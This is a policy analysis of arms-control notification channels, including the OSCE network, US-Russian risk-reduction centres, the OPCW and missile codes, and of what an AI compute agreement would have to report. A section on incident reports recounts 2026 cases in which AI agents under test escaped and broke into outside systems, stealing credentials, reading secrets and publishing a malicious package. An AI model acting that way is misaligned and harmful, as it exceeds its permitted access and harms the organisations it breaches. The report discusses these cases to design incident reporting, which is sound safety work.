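Belarus also attended the meetings on 14 and 16 February, but the Delegation of Belarus (2022) said its attendance should not be read as support for using the procedure against it. It argued the exercise was below the thresholds for notification, and it invited Lithuania and Latvia to watch the final days. Lithuania welcomed the invitation but also wanted the figures. According to the OSCE's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), the official record of the second meeting, a Belarusian general had already announced that almost the whole Belarusian army would take part. That is hard to reconcile with an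 exercise of fewer than 9,000 troops.

Ukraine sent its request to Russia on 11 February. Late on 13 February, when the 48 hours had passed, Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, announced that Russia had not answered, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine calls for urgent OSCE meeting after Russia ignores Kyiv request*. He asked for a meeting with Russia and all the other participating States.

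Russia sent a formal reply on 14 February, about a day late, although some accounts leave this out. Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokesperson, described the reply the next day in remarks quoted in Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*. Russia denied that it was conducting any significant military activity that required notice. It concluded that the procedure did not apply and that it did not have to attend any meetings.

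Forty-four states attended the consultations on 16 February, but Russia did not. It also stayed away from the joint meeting on 18 February, which lasted two hours and ten minutes, and invaded Ukraine six days later.

Russia and Belarus relied on the same gap in the rules. The document sets numerical thresholds for the exercises that states must give notice of, but its procedure for unusual military activity applies only to activities that are "militarily significant", and the two governments insisted on judging that for themselves. Ukraine told the meeting that it considered the Russian build-up significant. If the state under suspicion can overrule the state that raised the concern, it can avoid the procedure whenever it likes.

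### What the other states learned

Ukraine could estimate the number of troops at the border without information from Russia. According to the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), the record of the meeting on 18 February, Ukraine estimated that there were between 126,500 and 150,000, with more than 1,800 tanks. Canada cited satellite images that showed more units arriving, while Russia claimed that some had finished their exercises and were going home. The other governments lacked a credible account of why the troops were there and when they would leave.

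Several delegations treated the lack of an answer as a sign of concealment. Latvia said that if Belarus gave no concrete information, the others had every reason to conclude that Belarus and Russia had something to hide. Canada asked what Russia had to hide if its claims were true.

They were right to be suspicious, but Russia's refusal was weak evidence of an invasion. Russia had also refused to explain itself in April 2021 and did not invade that spring, so a government that knew only how Russia had behaved in the procedure could hardly have told the two cases apart. The size of the force and the satellite images were much better warnings.

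The written denial was more useful than silence, because other states could compare it with what they saw. The US State Department's *2023 arms control treaty compliance report* (2023) later made this comparison in detail. It identified three concentrations of Russian forces just before the invasion, in Belarus, near Belgorod and in Crimea. Together they had almost 60 battalion tactical groups, units of several hundred soldiers with their own tanks and artillery. Each concentration almost certainly exceeded at least one of the thresholds for notification: 9,000 troops, 500 armoured personnel carriers or 250 artillery pieces. A concentration could have stayed below all three only if every group in it was badly short of both people and equipment.

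Russia had notified none of the three. The State Department is not a neutral judge of Russian conduct, but the invasion confirmed that the forces were large and ready to fight. Russia's reply to Ukraine was therefore misleading as well as late, and the other governments had grounds to say so before the war began.

### Whether the network failed

One view is that the system failed when Europe needed it most. After the invasion, a delegation quoted by Simonet admitted that "all prevention and transparency efforts" had failed to prevent the war. Glod concludes that the war made many of the OSCE's military tools ineffective. In August 2022, Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defence minister, said that the Vienna Document was still formally in force but had no prospect of being carried out. His prediction was accurate for Russia, though his government was largely responsible for that.

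In *Correcting Russia's false claims about the OSCE*, from February 2026, the British ambassador to the OSCE, Holland, argued by contrast that the participating States had made full use of the available procedures before the invasion, and that the failure was Russia's refusal to take part in good faith. Britain has an interest in this interpretation, since it spares the governments that relied on the procedures blame, but the sequence of events supports it. The requests arrived, the deadlines passed, the meetings took place within days, and the attendance record is public.

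The first view is a fair judgement of the Vienna Document as a way to prevent a deliberate attack. The document was designed to prevent wars that start by mistake, and there is no sign that Russia misunderstood what Ukraine was doing with its army. The view is much less fair as a judgement of the network, because a faster or more secure channel would have delivered the same denial.

Having Russia's conduct on record may have had limited value, however. The procedure gave 44 governments a common set of facts, and Ukraine hoped they would use the recommendations as a basis for action in Brussels and other capitals. Nothing in the public record shows that any government changed its policy because of the meetings. Ukraine pointed out that Russia had ignored the recommendations of April 2021 and brought in more troops.

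The other argument for the network is that it kept a channel open for later use. The channel's most urgent use is the procedure for explaining unusual military activities, but Graef found in March 2025 that states had not applied that procedure during the war. Asking Russia to explain troop movements inside Ukraine would serve little purpose. The procedure could become more useful after a ceasefire, when a government might again want to show that a convoy near the front was only a rotation of troops.

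### What still travels over the network in 2026

The Vienna Document still applies to all 57 participating States, and most of them continue to send annual data, calendars of exercises and invitations. Russia and the West now exchange little or nothing about inspections, because Russia stopped accepting them in 2022 and the EU and NATO states no longer carry them out in Russia or Belarus.

The best public evidence of the routine traffic is a list of complaints that Kravchenko made in June 2025 about notifications Russia had received late or not at all that year. According to this list, twelve states, including Germany, Britain and the United States, had been late in telling Russia how many evaluation visits they had to accept, and Czechia, Ukraine and Ireland had not told it at all. Five states had sent their calendars of exercises late.

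Lateness is a minor offence. The complaint also shows that more than three years into the war, some of Ukraine's main supporters were still sending Russia routine military notifications, and Russia was still checking whether they arrived on time.

Kravchenko also gave the full reference numbers of five notifications that other states had kept from Russia. One, from Estonia, was CBM/EE/25/0004/F41/O, which contains the country code, the year, a serial number and the format. If each country numbers its messages in order, Russia could have noticed that number 4 was missing. But the gap would not have revealed that the message was an invitation to observe military activities, so a recipient probably told Russia.

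Russia sends almost no notifications. According to the US State Department, Russia's only Vienna Document notifications in 2024 were quarterly summaries of the notifications it had sent, and each summary listed only the previous summary. The summaries contained no information about the Russian army, but they show that Russia still had a working connection and an official who sent them on time.

Russia probably remains connected in 2026, although no public source confirms it. The most recent firm evidence is Kravchenko's list from June 2025. Russia remains active in the OSCE. Its envoy, Dmitry Polyansky, called the organisation the only channel for putting Russia's position directly to Western countries (Sputnik, *Russia Uses OSCE to Communicate Its Position to West*, 2026). The head of its arms control delegation, Iulia Zhdanova, addressed the Forum on 8 July (*Statement by Ms. Iulia Zhdanova*,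 2026). Staying connected also requires very little of Russia and lets it receive other states' data without providing its own.

Other governments have noticed this imbalance, and some have begun to leave Russia out. Bushuev complained that Estonia, France, Germany and the Netherlands openly refused to invite Russian observers, and that Czechia, Poland and Ukraine marked some of their documents as not for all participating States. The sender of a message on the network chooses its recipients. This lets the members of a smaller agreement write only to one another, but it also makes it easy for a state to drop one government from an exchange meant for everybody.

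Belarus has taken a different course from Russia. Before the joint exercise Zapad-2025 in September 2025, it invited all the participating States to watch the part on its territory. Bushuev said that observers from 23 countries came, including the United States, Hungary and Türkiye, but that most NATO and EU members ignored the invitation. Lithuania's 2022 objection still applies to such visits, since a host can choose what to show its guests. But the American officers who attended probably learned more than they would have from another quarterly summary.

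A full return to reporting looks unlikely for now. In April 2026 Zhdanova rejected small-group talks, led by Norway, on updating the Vienna Document and the exchange of military information. She said Russia would not recognise anything agreed without all 57 states, and would consider new measures only if the West gave up what she called its destructive course. No technical change to the network would meet these political conditions. If Russia decided to resume its existing reports, it could probably send them from the station it already has.

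## How bilateral risk-reduction centres work, and other multilateral channels

Russia has almost stopped reporting to other states over the OSCE network, but it still tells the United States before it launches a long-range missile. These notices fall under a separate agreement and use a direct link between the Russian defence ministry and the US State Department. Each end of the link has a bilateral risk-reduction centre, a national office that exchanges notifications with its counterpart round the clock.

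### The 1987 agreement

In 1982, two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, proposed "crisis control centers" in Washington and Moscow. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), the senators' working group wanted the centres' staff to discuss nuclear doctrine and stay in close contact during an incident of nuclear terrorism, as well as pass on messages. Several alarms in the autumn of 1983 strengthened the case for the centres, including one in which the Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported five American missile launches.

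Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in November 1985 to have experts study the idea, and their foreign ministers signed an agreement on 15 September 1987. It was narrower than the senators' plan, because the centres would transmit notifications but not manage crises. Some American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of narrowing the proposal in order to limit Congress's influence. But according to CIA reports from the talks, cited by Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the American delegation suggested several roles, including notices of military exercises, and the Soviet delegation insisted on nuclear matters only. The reports were internal, so they are fairly good evidence.

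Under the agreement, published by the US State Department, each government runs its own centre, and the two sides meet at least once a year to discuss how the link is working. Either side can end the agreement with 12 months' notice. At first, the only messages the centres had to transmit were notifications of ballistic missile launches, but either government could send other messages as a sign of goodwill.

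Both centres originally had the same model of fax machine, connected by two satellite circuits, one on the international Intelsat system and one on the Soviet Statsionar system. An encryption device combined each message with random data from a floppy disk, and each government supplied keys to the other through its embassy. Operators could also type short messages to each other to coordinate a transmission.

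Messages from Washington were in English and those from Moscow were in Russian, so the receiving centre had to translate them. This is why the American centre has a Russian-speaking officer on every shift. The requirement for that officer presumably comes from a later treaty, because the 1987 agreement lets each government staff its centre as it sees fit.

In remarks published by the Reagan Library (1987), Reagan called the link between the US and Soviet risk-reduction centres the first new direct channel between Washington and Moscow since the 1963 hotline. It uses similar technology to the hotline but is separate from it.

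The centres began operating on 1 April 1988. The first American treaty notification went out five days later, and the first Soviet one arrived on 2 June. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles, took effect at about that time. By the end of the year the centres had exchanged 1,800 messages, almost all of them about that treaty, according to the US State Department. The link was useful from the start mainly because the two countries needed it for treaty notifications.

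### New partners for the American centre

When the Soviet Union broke up, four of the new states had nuclear weapons on their territory. Russia took over the Soviet end of the link. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed in May 1992 to carry out the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), and the United States set up a separate link with each of them in 1994 and 1995. The five-party treaty therefore used four links, all to Washington. Public sources do not show whether the four former Soviet states had similar links with one another.

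A December 2020 US State Department statement, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, still listed all four countries as partners. By then the links were no longer identical, because Kazakhstan's had moved to a virtual private network over the internet in 2011. By 2023 Ukraine had updated its agreement and modernised its link, while Kazakhstan was still negotiating a new agreement. Because the links are separate, a slow negotiation with one country does not delay the others, but the American centre has to maintain several systems.

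The same office has run the American end of the OSCE network since November 1991, and the Russian centre has run the Russian end. An American watch officer could therefore receive a missile notification from Russia over a private link and, on the same shift, a Spanish reply about an evaluation visit through the server in Vienna.

### How many messages arrive

The American centre's director, Jody Daniel, gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov the number of notifications it handled each year from 2017 to 2022. These are the largest categories for 2022. The New START treaty limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons at the time.

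| Agreement | Partner or channel | Received | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Russia | 891 | 1,182 |
| Vienna Document | OSCE network | 1,561 | 36 |
| CFE Treaty | OSCE network | 844 | 55 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Organisation in The Hague | 77 | 122 |
| Missile code of conduct | Contact point in Vienna | 66 | 114 |

The New START traffic was roughly balanced, as one would expect between two countries with similar arsenals. Under the Vienna Document, the United States received about 43 notifications for each one it sent, because dozens of governments sent it copies of their messages. The Vienna Document and the CFE Treaty together accounted for about 70 per cent of what the centre received, but only 6 per cent of what it sent. A government that joins a multilateral exchange therefore mainly needs people who can read and sort messages.

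Lachowski estimated that the OSCE network carried 250,000 messages a year in the early 2000s. If this figure includes every copy of each message, each of the 47 connected states received about 5,300 a year. That is plausible, since the United States received 3,774 in 2019 under the Vienna Document, the CFE Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty.

### What the US–Russian link carries in 2026

New START produced more than 25,000 notifications. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 and said it would resume only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. The United States kept sending its own notifications until June, hoping Russia would return. That December, American officials expected Russia's notifications to fall below 10 per cent of their 2019 level, according to *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023).

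The treaty expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The newspaper's source said in August that the two governments were not holding talks.

The two governments have continued to notify each other of missile launches. A 1988 agreement, published by the Federation of American Scientists, requires them to send these notices through the centres. Deccan Herald's *Russia, US warn each other about planned launches of intercontinental ballistic missiles* (2024) reports that Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in December 2024 that Russia gave at least 24 hours' notice, including the date, the launch site and the area where the warhead would land, and that the United States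 provided similar information.

There is good evidence that this was still true in August 2026. *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), from the French research institute Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique, states that both countries had been carrying out the 1988 agreement. The Russian foreign ministry said that it sent such notices to the United States on a reciprocal basis, according to the state broadcaster RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

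It is less clear what else the link carries. Under the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990), each side gives 14 days' notice of one large exercise a year involving heavy bombers. The agreement has no end date, but it does not appear in recent public statements about the link. Until at least 2022, each side sent the other eight messages a year under two older treaties on nuclear explosions.

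In 2023 the operators also tested the line every two hours, or about 4,380 times a year. That is more than twice the number of New START notifications the two sides exchanged in 2022. No public source confirms that they kept to this schedule in 2026.

A tested line can be valuable even if it carries few messages. On 11 September 2001, the attack on the Pentagon cut the building's line to Moscow just as American forces were moving to a higher state of alert. The State Department used its risk-reduction centre to tell the Russian defence ministry that the alert was not directed at Russia.

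Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with an incident in 1995. Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they were going to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. When Russian radar detected the rocket, President Boris Yeltsin put the country's nuclear forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice through the Russian centre would have reached the right people, which is likely, since the centre is inside the defence ministry. But because the Norwegian notice was lost between two ministries in Moscow, a direct link avoids that problem only if it ends in the right office. Gottemoeller and Zhukov also accept that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented an accidental escalation.

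### Chemical weapons declarations in The Hague

When the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, the American centre also began communicating with an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The convention's parties submit declarations to the OPCW, whose staff evaluate them and plan inspections.

For years, national authorities sent most of this information to their diplomats in The Hague by diplomatic pouch, even when the declarations were electronic files, and the diplomats handed it over in person (OPCW, 2014). To avoid the delays this caused, the OPCW introduced its Secure Information Exchange System in 2014.

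By 21 April 2026, 69 states had registered, just over a third of the convention's parties. The OPCW had received 72 annual declarations for 2025, 42 of them through the system, according to OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026). Twelve years after the launch, about four in ten declarations still arrived some other way. Annual declarations are rarely urgent, so governments have little reason to change how they send them.

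The OPCW's staff read the declarations and can question them. In 2025 they used the system to send 44 states diplomatic notes about discrepancies. Twice that year they sent 35 states redacted versions of declarations. A government can therefore give inspectors sensitive details without giving all of them to its rivals. In the Vienna Document's annual exchange, by contrast, each state sends the same data to everyone. The drawback of the OPCW's system is that governments have to trust the OPCW to keep the full versions secret. They also have to trust it to notice when something is wrong, because they cannot check the redacted parts themselves.

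### Missile notices through Vienna

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, a political commitment from 2002, covers launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. Subscribing states give notice before each launch. Each year they also declare their policies and the number and general class of rockets they launched the year before. The Austrian foreign ministry in Vienna acts as the central contact and coordinates the exchange, according to the ministry's *HCOC*.

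The American centre began e-mailing notices to this contact in May 2010, starting with one for the next day's launch of the space shuttle Atlantis. The European Union paid for a new website in 2011, and states now share notices on a dedicated platform. The American centre's figures list no incoming notices for 2017 or 2018, perhaps because officials were reading them on the website.

Subscribing to the code is free, and a state without missiles only has to fill in a standard form once a year, according to Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Welcome Package for Outreach Events 2023-2025* (2024). This probably helps explain why the code has 145 subscribing states. The obligations are also light for states with missiles, because the code sets no deadline for launch notices and does not firmly define which launches they must cover.

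China has not subscribed. In July 2026 it tested a submarine-launched missile that came down about 300 kilometres east of Tonga. It warned several countries, but the US State Department complained that China's notice came only a few hours before the launch and contained too little detail.

In the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, 2026), the United States and 40 other governments called on 11 August for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches, including the general class of missile and the launch window, area and direction. China's ambassador rejected the statement as political and argued that neither the code nor its earlier voluntary notices bound China. A better platform would not have changed China's position, since China had already shown that it could reach the governments it wanted to warn.

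### Pairs of states and connections to a server

The private link between Washington and Moscow works well for two governments, but the number of links needed to connect every pair of states directly rises quickly as more join. Each of n states would need a link to the n − 1 others, and each link serves two states, so the total is n(n − 1)/2. If all the states connect through a central server, as in the OSCE network, they need only n links.

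| States | Pairs | Connections to a central server |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 57 | 1,596 | 57 |

Two states don't need a central server because one direct link connects them. Three states need three connections with or without a server. With four states, a server reduces the number of connections from six to four.

The 1,596 links that the formula gives are arrangements governments have to maintain, not separate cables, because one internet connection lets a ministry reach all the others. Each pair has to exchange encryption keys, test the connection, keep contact details up to date and coordinate upgrades. If 57 states tested every link as often as Washington and Moscow tested theirs in 2023, each centre would take part in 672 tests a day, or about one every two minutes.

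Modern encryption can reduce this work. Each government could publish one key for all the others to use, which would mean 57 public keys instead of 1,596 shared secrets. Software could also run most of the tests. But every government would still have to check that the other 56 keys were genuine, and a common office would probably do that for them.

### How the four channels compare

| | US–Russian link | OSCE network | OPCW system | Missile code |
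|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees a message | The other government | The recipients the sender chooses, often all states | OPCW staff, who may share a redacted version | Subscribing states |
| Speed | Almost immediate, with staff always at both ends | 30 seconds on average in 2003 | Electronic, but many states still use slower means | Electronic, with no deadline for sending |
| Confidentiality | Confidential unless both sides agree otherwise | Encrypted against outsiders | Mostly classified documents | Open to all subscribers on the platform |
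| Cost | Each government pays for its own end | Shared budget, plus national staff | The OPCW runs the system | No fee, and Austria runs the contact point |
| If one state leaves | The exchange ends | The others can continue | The others can continue | The others can continue |

Speed is the least important difference between the four channels, because all of them can now deliver a file electronically. The time a message takes depends mostly on when the government sends it and whether somebody is there to read it. To stay ready, the American centre runs three shifts a day and maintains two back-up sites and both satellite and undersea cable connections to Russia. Public sources do not say how much this costs, but few small countries could justify the same arrangements for one partner.

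The bilateral link offers the most privacy, but a dispute over a third country can still stop the exchange of data. Russia had objected to sending Vienna Document data because other states could pass it to Ukraine. A private link to Washington reduces the number of governments that might do so, yet Russia also suspended New START, including its data exchange, over Ukraine.

Bilateral and multilateral channels differ much more in how an exit affects them. When Russia suspended New START, it ended almost all the regular data passing between the American and Russian centres. The Open Skies exchange continued after the United States left the treaty in 2020, although the number of notifications the American centre received fell from 915 in 2019 to 533 in 2020 and apparently to none in 2021.

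If Russia left the OSCE network, 56 of the 1,596 pairs of states (3.5 per cent) would disappear, though the share of information lost would be far greater. Poland and Sweden could still exchange data through the same server.

### Proposals for more centres

Gottemoeller and Zhukov want Britain, France and China to set up centres and form a network with the United States and Russia. The five governments would start with briefings on how they exchange notifications now, while working on an agreement about missile launches. Once they were used to exchanging notifications, they would build a common technical platform. A special format for crisis messages would alert the receiving government at once. A shared server would need half as many connections as linking each pair of the five states separately.

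Others have made narrower proposals. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, suggested that the same five countries notify each other of launches. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) recommends using US-China summits to build on the notice China gave before a missile test in 2024. It also recommends reviving the two countries' working group on crisis communications and forming a group of East Asian states to encourage China to join the missile code.

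China is the main obstacle to these plans. Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that its government is not used to routine communications without constant supervision from above. They suggest that governments approve the formats in advance, so senior officials do not have to clear every message. China already exchanges launch notices with Russia and, under a 1996 agreement, yearly data on forces with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. It could therefore probably run such a centre, but it may not want one with the United States.

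Another objection is that centres cannot stop a government that is deliberately raising the risk of war. Gottemoeller and Zhukov accept this and defend the centres only as a way to prevent misunderstandings. They also ask whether more transparency always makes both sides safer. A country with a small nuclear force may rely on hiding its missiles, and detailed reports could make them easier to destroy. This argument is serious against exchanging data on bases and movements, but weak against launch notices, which reveal little that other countries' sensors would not soon detect.

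The American centre may not be able to find enough staff to cover more languages round the clock, so it has been testing machine translation.

On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Xi Jinping did not repeat his country's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts in their arsenals before China would discuss arms control.

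Launch notices would be a modest place to start. Russia already exchanges them with the United States and with China, but the United States and China have no standing arrangement with each other. One more bilateral agreement would fill that gap. With only three states, a central server would not reduce the number of connections.

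## What an AI compute agreement would have to send, and to whom

As of December 2026, no international agreement in force appears to require states to declare their AI chips or data centres. The closest arrangement is a planned warning channel between the United States and China. The two governments announced this "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents in September, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

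Nothing announced so far gives this channel a role in reporting chips. The talks at which the United States proposed it left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). In mid-November, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). That month, the United States also joined eight partners in an effort to protect AI supply networks from risks involving China (EconoTimes, *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, 2026). Because that effort is directed against China, it is a poor starting point for a data exchange that includes China.

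The best guide to what states would have to send is therefore a group of proposals by researchers.

### What the proposals would make states declare

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a register of where chips are, and five include reports on how much computing the chips' owners use. Only four set thresholds, and these differ widely.

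The proposals measure computing in two ways. One is the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The other is the speed of a group of chips, which is easier to picture as a number of Nvidia H100 AI chips, each performing about 10^15 operations a second.

The table compares three proposals from 2025: a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and others; and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre. Activity above the lower thresholds would be monitored under the draft treaty and would need a licence under the other two proposals.

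| Proposal | Training runs controlled above | Training runs banned above | Groups of chips controlled above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | About 100 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | About 1,000 H100s |

The draft treaty has detailed rules on reporting. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. Their threshold of 16 H100s is low. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a university laboratory could own enough to be covered. Each state would have to:

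- register every group of chips above the threshold within 120 days, giving the location, type, number, serial numbers and connections between the chips;
- update the register at least every 90 days;
- give 14 days' notice before moving chips, even within its own territory, and wait for approval;
- report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, and give access to the code and data.

States would send all this to a new technical body, which would pass all of it to the United States and China. Those two governments would govern the agreement together and could share sensitive information with other states of their choice, but the draft does not guarantee other states access to one another's registers. France, for example, might receive very little information even though it would declare as much as any other state.

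Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing, probably correctly, that the United States and China lead in AI and will want to verify compliance for themselves. But the draft treaty offers small states less in return for reporting than the Vienna Document, which gives them every other state's data.

Its authors accept that governments are not ready to adopt it and suggest reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. An agreement at that first stage would resemble the Vienna Document much more than the full treaty would.

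### Six kinds of message

States would probably need six kinds of message, whatever thresholds they chose. The ratings below are judgements based on the proposals and on experience with military data.

| Message | How urgent | How confidential | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline declaration of all sites | Low, with months to prepare | Low for each site's location and size, high for serial numbers | All parties, with full details for inspectors |
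| Periodic update | Low, with a date known in advance | The same as the baseline | The same as the baseline |
| Notice of a new data centre | Low, because construction takes months or years | Mostly low, because large sites are easy to see | All parties, with full details for inspectors |
| Notice of a chip transfer | Moderate, with days or weeks to act | High until delivery, because the route would help thieves | The sending and receiving states, and inspectors |
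| Inspection request and reply | High, with hours to act | High until inspectors arrive | The inspected state, inspectors and whoever approves the visit |
| Incident report | Very high if the incident is continuing | Low for a short warning, high for technical details | Affected states first, then the others |

Speed matters most for the last two. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state must let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours. A state that receives a message of concern from another state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.

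The 24 hours start only when the United States and China both approve the inspection, and the draft sets no deadline for their decision. Either of them could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres, and a fast channel would do little to prevent this.

Inspections can also cover only part of what states declare. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as feasible today but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The draft treaty caps these special inspections at 20 a year in each country. For most sites, other governments would depend on routine declarations and whatever monitoring equipment the agreement allowed.

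### What an incident report would contain

In 2026, several AI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into real computer systems during tests. These cases show what one government would need to tell another.

An incident format should accept "unknown" as an answer, because the sender may not know which AI model was involved. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know which model was behind the agent. On 21 July OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped and were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If a form had required the model's name, Hugging Face could not have completed its warning for several days.

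It should also allow for updates. By the end of July, OpenAI had found that the incident affected more outside organisations than it had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). A month later, it was also known that the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

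Anthropic, another AI developer, then searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents of its own. It published details in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The table rewrites one of them as a report between governments.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | First report, 30 July 2026 |
| Discovery | 24 July, during the developer's review of its test records |
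| AI system | Claude Mythos 5, without the safeguards of the public version |
| What it did | Published a malicious software package, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems |
| Extent | 15 systems installed the package |
| Still continuing? | No, the package was online for about an hour |
| Cause | The test machines had internet access by mistake |
| Who already knows | The testing partner, the package registry and the affected organisations that Anthropic could reach |
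| Countries affected | Not given |

The last field would matter most to a foreign ministry, but Anthropic did not need to fill it in for a public account. A company may not know which countries the victims' servers are in, so governments might have to work that out together.

The deadline for reporting an incident would have to run from its discovery. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, which dated from January. A rule requiring a report within 24 hours of the event would have put the company's government in breach before it knew about the case.

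The explanation for an incident can also change. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded in September that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that their targets were real. A format should keep the facts and the suspected cause in separate fields, and mark the cause as provisional.

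The victim reported the first case and the developer reported the others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further case, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported an incident from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. A victim, a developer or a government tester might be the first to know about an incident, so each would need a way to reach its national contact point.

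Governments would probably have to send the report in two parts. A short warning could go to everybody, while the technical details went only to the states and companies that needed them to protect themselves. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, and if a government described such a flaw to 19 others before anyone had fixed it, any of them could exploit it.

It is debatable whether incident reports belong in a compute agreement. None of these incidents required anyone to break a limit on chips, and the reporting duties in the draft treaty cover chips, training and research. But a register of data centres would help a government find where an agent was running and whom to call to shut it down.

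### How many messages there would be

Suppose 20 states join an agreement and declare 500 data centres between them. Each state sends all the others two updates and two notices of changes a year for each of its sites.

500 sites × 4 messages = 2,000 messages a year

2,000 messages × 19 recipients = 38,000 deliveries a year

The average state would send 100 messages a year and receive 1,900, or about five a day. That is fewer than the 2,405 notifications the American risk-reduction centre received under the Vienna Document and the CFE Treaty in 2022. Since data centres are unevenly spread, few states would be close to the average. A state with 200 of the 500 sites would send 800 messages and receive 1,200.

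The total depends heavily on the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The assumption of 500 sites fits a threshold of about 10 megawatts. For sites above 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100s, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000. These figures include data centres with few or no AI chips, so states would have to declare fewer. But 10,000 declared sites would produce 760,000 deliveries a year, about three times as many as Lachowski estimated for the whole OSCE network in the early 2000s.

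How often states report makes much less difference. If they updated each site four times a year instead of twice, as the draft treaty roughly requires, 500 sites would produce 57,000 deliveries. Each state could also put all its sites into one file per update. Two such files a year from each state, plus the 1,000 separate change notices, would make 1,040 messages and 19,760 deliveries.

Under the draft treaty, the 2,000 messages would go to the technical body, which would copy them to Washington and Beijing. With three recipients, that makes at most 6,000 deliveries.

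A low threshold also makes the declarations harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program searching satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, but the result is convincing because a large site needs conspicuous cooling equipment, while 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Because other governments could not easily find small sites themselves, they would learn most from declarations of those sites but would also have trouble telling whether the declarations were complete.

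### A format for a new data centre

The draft treaty has no separate notice for a new data centre. Other states would find out about one when its owner moved chips in, or from the next register. An earlier notice, perhaps 90 days before the first chips arrive, would give inspectors time to see the building while it was still empty. It would be little extra work for the owner, who has to arrange the site's power supply and cooling long before then.

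The format below follows the OSCE's model. The entries are invented.

| No. | Field | Entry | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sending state and message number | Norway, 2028/14 | All parties |
| 2 | New notice or correction | New notice | All parties |
| 3 | Permanent site number | NO-007 | All parties |
| 4 | Location | Coordinates of the main building | All parties |
| 5 | Owner of the building, owner of the chips and operator, with their countries | Norwegian property company; American cloud company owns the chips and operates the site | All parties |
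| 6 | Dates of first chip delivery and opening | 1 March and 1 June 2028 | All parties |
| 7 | Computing capacity at opening and at full size | 20,000 and 60,000 H100-equivalents | All parties |
| 8 | Maximum power supply | 60 megawatts | All parties |
| 9 | Main use: training, running models, both or other | Running models | All parties |
| 10 | Type and number of chips at opening, and how they connect | 8,000 chips, each equal to 2.5 H100s; network plan attached | Inspectors |
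| 11 | Serial numbers | File to follow on delivery | Inspectors |
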